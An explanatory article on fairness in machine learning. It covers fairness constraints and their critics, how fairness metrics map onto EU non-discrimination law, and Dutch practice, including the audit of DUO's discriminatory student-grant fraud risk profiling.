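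Degrading a medical system for one group harms patients needlessly. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it also shows a lack of equal concern, weakens solidarity, contributes to stigma and wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged people. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice. Their view is closer to that of Weerts and colleagues than it sounds, because Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude cases in which one group's loss produces another's gain, as it may when interviews are scarce.

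They propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to meet a set standard instead of requiring equality between groups. In the example with 100 qualified people in each group, a developer could require the model to find at least 85% of them. Group A already meets the standard at 90%, and B has to rise from 70% to 85%. Rejecting more people in A would not bring the model closer to the target, so the developer has no reason to level down. The developer must still choose the minimum and decide how many extra false positives in B are acceptable. A minimum also doesn't solve the problem of invalid labels.

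Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, describe harm to individuals within a group. A model "cherry-picks" if it meets a fairness constraint by selecting weaker members of a minority while passing over better candidates from the same minority. The lottery in group A has a similar effect, since it selects some people with low scores and rejects others with high ones. Favier and Calders show that models optimised for both performance and a fairness metric often have to cherry-pick to some degree, although researchers had commonly assumed that only a malicious developer would build such a model. Their proofs use techniques from the mathematics of dividing a cake fairly, treating the dataset as the cake and the model as the rule that divides it among the labels. The University of Antwerp lists the paper's subtitle as "fairness is NOT an optimization problem". Calders had helped to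 introduce the optimisation approach fifteen years earlier.

### The defence of constraints

A constraint is easiest to justify when the developer knows what caused the gap. Suppose that managers mark every woman's appraisal five points too low and the company interviews anyone with a score of 70. A woman then needs a real performance of 75 to get an interview, and lowering her cut-off to 65 restores the standard that men already face. Weerts and colleagues accept this case. The separate cut-offs correct for the managers' unequal treatment of women, even though they look like unequal treatment themselves.

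There is also a practical argument for a lower cut-off, since it may be the only help available to some people. A hiring manager cannot repair the school system, and correctly diagnosing its failures does not help an applicant who needs a job now. Weerts and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to address the root causes of inequality at a single point of decision.

They reply that the correction has to fit the way the bias arose. If half the women have managers who mark them ten points too low and the rest receive accurate scores, the average error is still five points, so a developer might again set the women's cut-off at 65. Women with accurate scores then need a real performance of 65, while women with biased managers still need 75. The selection rates of men and women may look equal, but the women who suffered the bias remain at a disadvantage. To avoid this, the developer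 needs evidence about the bias itself, and with that evidence she can set the cut-offs directly instead of searching for ones that equalise the rates.

The Goodhart paper does not reject constraints altogether. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that its examples are highly stylised and cover only the direct, short-term effects of a single model. The examples show that a constraint can fail and how, but not how often. Weerts and colleagues also note that organisations tend to leave "technical" choices to machine learning practitioners, who may have no moral standing to decide what a just distribution is. They therefore want developers to be open about the moral reasoning behind a design.

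### The wrong unit of analysis

Some critics doubt that the algorithm is the right thing to examine. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in his 2022 lecture *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* that researchers mostly use quantitative methods in ways that justify the status quo, and that the methods currently do more harm than good. One of his concerns is data that capture a single moment, because small disadvantages can add up over time. Suppose a career has five stages, and at each one a woman's chance of advancing is 90% of a man's. An audit of any one stage would find a modest gap, or miss it in a small sample. Her chance of advancing through all five stages would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of his.

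De Winkel, Kernahan and Dobbe (2025) made a related proposal at the fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, held at Eindhoven University of Technology from 30 June to 2 July 2025. Weerts and Pechenizkiy helped to organise the workshop and edited its proceedings with four colleagues, according to PMLR's *European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). The paper, *Towards a system-theoretic approach to algorithmic (un)fairness*, proposed concepts and tools from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system. Accidents can happen when components that each work as designed interact badly, and unfairness can arise in the same way. For example, a fraud model may have equal error rates for two groups while investigators question one group more aggressively, or while members of that group find it harder to appeal, and adjusting the model's error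 rates would not remove the cause.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy accept much of this. They say that a model is usually one step in a longer sequence of decisions, and point out that an invitation to an interview does not guarantee fair treatment in the rest of the selection process. Unlike the more radical critics, they still consider what would justify a constraint on that one step.

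## Fairness metrics set against discrimination law and Dutch practice (2023 to 2026)

Courts also have to decide whether a difference between groups is acceptable, and in the European Union they do so without relying on any one metric. Weerts and Pechenizkiy wrote *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) with the legal scholars Raphaële Xenidis and Henrik Palmer Olsen and the researcher Fabien Tarissan. The paper compares fairness metrics with the law, examining which kinds of algorithmic unfairness the law covers and whether a metric can show that a system complies with it.

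### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. The law allows only a few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group without objective justification. For example, a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police applicants applies to both sexes but excludes far more women than men. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated such a rule as possible indirect discrimination.

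Someone who claims discrimination must first give the judge reason to suspect it. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer or agency, which can justify an indirect disadvantage by meeting four conditions. Weerts applies these conditions to algorithms in her 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

| Condition | What the organisation must show | How a fraud algorithm could fail |
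|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | It is meeting a real and lawful need | The aim is itself discriminatory |
| Suitability | The selection criteria help to achieve the aim | The algorithm finds honest mistakes instead of fraud |
| Necessity | No reasonable alternative would disadvantage the group less | Random checks would work almost as well |
| Proportionality | The benefits outweigh the harm | A few extra cases of fraud come at the price of many intrusive home visits |

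Most algorithms meet the first condition easily. A model's accuracy is mainly relevant to the second, and only if its labels are valid. An alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well, so an organisation cannot defend a model just by showing that it is the most accurate one available.

### "The law is not a decision tree"

The 2023 paper is subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree" because judges weigh the circumstances of each case instead of following a fixed series of rules to a yes or no. The Court also rarely relies on statistics. The law therefore does not set the limit that developers may hope for on their fairness metric.

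In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation after dismissal. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller share of women qualified, but it did not make the gap of 8.5 percentage points a general limit. In another case, a cut to large pensions affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, saw no particular disadvantage to men, because they had larger pensions as a result of higher pay and more management jobs. The gap in rates would be the same size if the cut had mostly affected women, but the legal assessment might differ because the cut could then have made an existing inequality worse.

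Weerts and colleagues trace the difficulty to the idea of equality. "Treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone decides which cases are alike. Choosing equalized odds over demographic parity means accepting the recorded label as a reason for treating people differently. They argue that the Court has to make similar choices, and that it often leaves its reasons unstated or applies them inconsistently. The paper concludes that developers should explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, instead of looking for the correct value of a metric.

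Levelling down is contrary to the Court's case law. When an employer had given a religious holiday benefit to only some workers, the Court ruled that the employer had to extend it to the others and could not simply withdraw it. However, EU directives do not protect people from discrimination based on income, and the Court has not explicitly recognised discrimination that arises only from a combination of characteristics, such as age and sexual orientation. Because of these gaps, a system can be lawful and still cause a fairness-related harm.

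### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Removing sex from a model's inputs does not always rule out direct discrimination, because another variable may be so closely tied to sex that using it is equivalent to using sex itself. The Court reached this conclusion about pregnancy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), which Weerts wrote with Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, Reuben Binns and Jeremias Adams-Prassl, but without Pechenizkiy, proposes a way to find such variables in algorithms. If using a variable counts as direct discrimination, an organisation generally cannot justify it, even if the variable improves its predictions.

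Their framework has two conditions. "Proxy capacity" means that a variable, or a combination of variables, is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. "Proxy use" means that the model relies on it in a way that significantly worsens someone's outcome.

A British case about a swimming pool illustrates the first condition. The pool was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 62 had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. The rule did not mention sex, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man who would have entered free but for his sex. Weerts and colleagues infer from such cases that the link has to follow from the characteristic itself and that a strong correlation is not enough, although no court has spelled this out.

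They looked for proxies in the Census Income data that Kamiran and Calders had used. On a scale of association from 0 to 1, a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex, because categories such as "own child" included both sexes. But the category "husband" contained 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contained 2,328 women and three men, so a developer who checked only the overall score could miss two almost perfect proxies. All 23 people from Laos were in the category for Asian and Pacific Islander people, but the case for an inextricable link is weaker here because the group is tiny and the Court has ruled that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

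To test for proxy use, a developer can change "wife" to "husband" in one person's record, leave the rest unchanged and compare the predictions. If the change turns a rejection into an interview, this is evidence that the model uses the proxy. The test is much harder to apply to a photograph or a writing style, because developers can't easily change only the part that reveals race or sex. Weerts and colleagues intend the framework to find warning signs, not to certify that a model is lawful.

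### Preventing discrimination or giving preference

Organisations that try to correct a disparity also face a legal risk. EU law generally permits positive action, which means measures that redress past discrimination, from targeted advertising to quotas. It does not require such measures, and the Court has been strict about quotas. In one case, an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man for a management post because women were underrepresented at that level. The Court rejected the policy behind this choice because it gave women automatic priority. It later accepted a policy that favoured equally qualified women but allowed a man's individual circumstances to change the outcome.

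In *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), Weerts, Xenidis and the same three colleagues as in 2023 consider what this means for fairness-aware machine learning. A lower cut-off for women resembles an automatic quota, so they expect courts to reject most such methods if the courts classify them as positive action. Courts might accept a version that treats candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified, prefers the underrepresented group within that range, and has a person review individual circumstances.

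But a correction gives preference only if the situation before it was neutral. Weerts and colleagues describe three mistaken assumptions of neutrality, about the data, the model and the decisions based on its predictions. If recruiters underrated women, the data were not neutral, and correcting for this prevents discrimination. Similarly, making a model more accurate for a group that it serves badly does not favour that group. In 2023 the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether adjusting its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

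The third assumption fails even when the predictions are accurate. Austria's employment service planned to give less support to job seekers with the best and the worst prospects, while Sweden uses predictions to give extra support to those with the worst prospects. Both policies depend on a value judgement about who should receive help.

The distinction between preventing discrimination and positive action is harder to apply when a gap has several causes. Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and that biased appraisals account for 5 percentage points of the gap and real differences in experience for the other 15. Removing the first 5 points would prevent discrimination, while equalising the rates could amount to positive action. The employer cannot determine this split from the data alone. Weerts and colleagues regard the boundary as partly artificial because it depends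 on which state of society one takes as normal. They would rather give organisations a positive duty to prevent discrimination, which could include checking accuracy across groups and justifying both the target variable and the way they turn predictions into decisions. Until legislators or courts adopt such a duty, an organisation can break the law by correcting too little or too much.

### What Dutch practitioners compare

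The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Eindhoven University of Technology which quantitative methods are common, how far they overlap with the legal test, and how developers use them. Weerts reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector between July and September 2025. All 14 compared selection rates and, where possible, error rates. None reported using the debiasing methods that researchers have developed since 2009, and several were reluctant to use them. Weerts had approached people who already worked on the responsible use of algorithms, so the interviews probably overstate how often Dutch organisations test for discrimination.

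She found that a comparison between groups resembles the test for indirect discrimination, but that the resemblance depends on four choices.

The first is the outcome. Selection is an advantage in hiring and a disadvantage in fraud control, where a higher risk score can count as a disadvantage even if it does not lead to a check. Some popular measures of a model's overall quality do not show who is more likely to be selected, so they are less useful for the legal test.

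The second is the personal characteristic, because the law protects different characteristics in different areas of life. An organisation may also want to test for differences by education, which Dutch equal treatment law does not yet list as a protected characteristic.

The third is the reference population, meaning the people in a comparable situation. Suppose 40% of the businesses that an agency checks in one sector have owners with a migration background. This looks like overrepresentation if the national share is 20%, but not if the share in that sector is also 40%.

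The last choice is the threshold for intervening. Computer scientists often use the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. The rule comes from guidelines on American employment law and has no legal force in the Netherlands. Even in the United States, it cannot prove or disprove discrimination by itself. It also doesn't account for how many people a gap affects. Rates of 4% and 5% have the same ratio as rates of 40% and 50%, but the gap is one person in a hundred in the first case and ten in the second.

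Weerts considers conditional demographic parity the closest match to the legal test if the organisation sets it up correctly. The metric compares people who are alike in some relevant respect, and she illustrates it with an invented hiring algorithm.

| Experience | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Much | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| All applicants | 60% | 33% | 27 points |

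These figures imply that half of the men but only about 6% of the women have much experience. If half of the women also had much experience, and the algorithm kept selecting women at the same rate at each experience level, it would select 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% of them. The overall gap would fall from 27 points to 5. Experience therefore explains most of the gap, but not the 10-point difference among applicants with little experience.

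Even if experience explains the gap, the employer still has to justify the requirement by showing that the job needs this much experience and that no reasonable alternative, perhaps a practical test, would exclude fewer women. Comparing only applicants with the same previous salary might also make a gap disappear, but because women often earn less, relying on past salaries can itself be indirect discrimination.

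### The student-grant checks

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home actually did. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), these grant recipients received about €200 a month more than students who lived with their parents. DUO's algorithm gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, lived closer to their parents or attended vocational education. Investigators then looked at information such as social media and who else lived at the address before deciding whom to visit.

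DUO commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit after journalists reported that, of the 376 students lawyers had assisted in these disputes, 367 had a migration background. That figure was not conclusive, because students who find a lawyer may differ from the others DUO checked. A better reference population is all students who received the grant. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) covers 298,882 of them, from 2014 and 2019. It counts students as having a non-European migration background if they, or at least one parent, were born outside Europe.

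The algorithm was twice as likely to label these students "high risk" as students of Dutch descent, partly because they tended to live closer to their parents after moving out, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). When investigators manually selected students for home visits, the ratio rose to 6.2. Much of the disparity came from these choices, so an audit of the risk scores alone would have missed it. Selbst and colleagues had argued that developers should not study a risk score separately from the people who act on it.

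Distance helps to explain the gap in risk scores, but DUO could not show that its criteria were suitable. DataGuidance reported that the Dutch data protection authority found the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. It also failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Without an evaluation, nobody could say whether the profile found more misuse than random checks would have.

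The consulting firm PwC also concluded that the system had led to indirect discrimination. Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf withdrew the risk profiles and had DUO select students at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

### Missing characteristics and missing labels

DUO had to ask Statistics Netherlands for aggregate figures on students' origins. Many organisations also lack such data, because European data protection law generally prohibits them from processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin or sexual orientation. One exception is a person's explicit consent, which must be free and specific. Another is substantial public interest, which requires a basis in national law, and Weerts found no Dutch law that provides one for discrimination testing in general.

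Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act contains a further exception for detecting and correcting bias. As Weerts described it in January 2026, the exception applied only to high-risk AI systems under strict conditions, and the courts still had to clarify which systems it covered. It therefore gave no general permission to collect sensitive data for an audit.

Some of the organisations in her interviews used postcodes as a rough substitute for migration background. Others looked to individual records at Statistics Netherlands, which do not include religion or sexual orientation. Researchers at a Dutch government institute for economic analysis have built a tool that lets a third party test an algorithm without giving the agency access to the sensitive data. The DUO auditors also tried a method that needs no such data. They grouped students with similar features and looked for the group that the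 algorithm treated worst. This group had a relatively large share of vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the figures on origin. The method can identify people who may be at a disadvantage, but someone still has to connect them to a protected characteristic.

Missing labels are a separate difficulty. Suppose an agency checks 100 of 1,000 people and finds 20 cases of fraud. Its false negative rate is zero if there is no fraud among the other 900, but 20 / 40 = 50% if there are 20 more cases. Without further assumptions, the agency cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, either overall or for each group.

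Random checks would provide better labels, but practitioners told Weerts that such checks are not always feasible. A bank should not lend to people who almost certainly cannot repay just to complete its dataset. Where violations are rare, an agency may need a very large sample to find any, and inspectors may feel they are wasting their time. DUO's switch to random checks removes the risk profile and produces the kind of data a later evaluation would need.

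### Firmer rules, or no profiling

The institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens in Dutch) published its own guidance with the study. In *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, it advises organisations to form a team with at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist. The team should describe the disadvantage in simple language before choosing a metric. If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and nobody can find a solution, the organisation may not use the algorithm.

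When the statistics are uncertain, the institute recommends not using the variable in question, following the Dutch motto "when in doubt, don't overtake". The organisation then bears the consequences of the uncertainty instead of the people it selects. The advice is easiest to follow for a short list of criteria like DUO's. In a complex model, the remaining variables may reproduce the same gap.

The practitioners in Weerts's study asked for more concrete guidelines on testing small groups and documenting decisions. They found proportionality especially hard to judge, and several said this judgement should not be left to them, though in practice it sometimes was. They already had many frameworks to complete, and some felt these turned a necessary discussion into a checklist.

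A new Dutch technical agreement on profiling algorithms is meant to help. Nearly thirty organisations, including government bodies, universities and NGOs, had written it by April 2026, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, and Weerts took part. The agreement is not binding, so it cannot give some practitioners the certainty they want. The 2023 paper gives a good reason not to make a numerical threshold binding, but that reason does not apply to procedures. A legislator could, for example, require every agency to evaluate its criteria regularly, which DUO failed to do.

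In June 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, naming DUO as one of the scandals behind its advice (Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’*, 2026). The commission warned that filtering citizens by postcode, education or income can easily introduce unlawful distinctions. According to Weerts' summary for Cursor, Amnesty International considers the government's record so poor that it may be better to give up such profiling altogether.

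Weerts agreed "to some extent". She called herself "still an engineer at heart" and said that profiling should be possible in some cases if an organisation really does it right. But she doubted whether it would be efficient, given the cost of developing and maintaining an algorithm and involving the necessary experts. If random checks find misuse in 5 of every 100 visits and a profile finds it in 8, the three extra cases have to justify the whole cost and any unequal burden on one group. Weerts suggested that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it.
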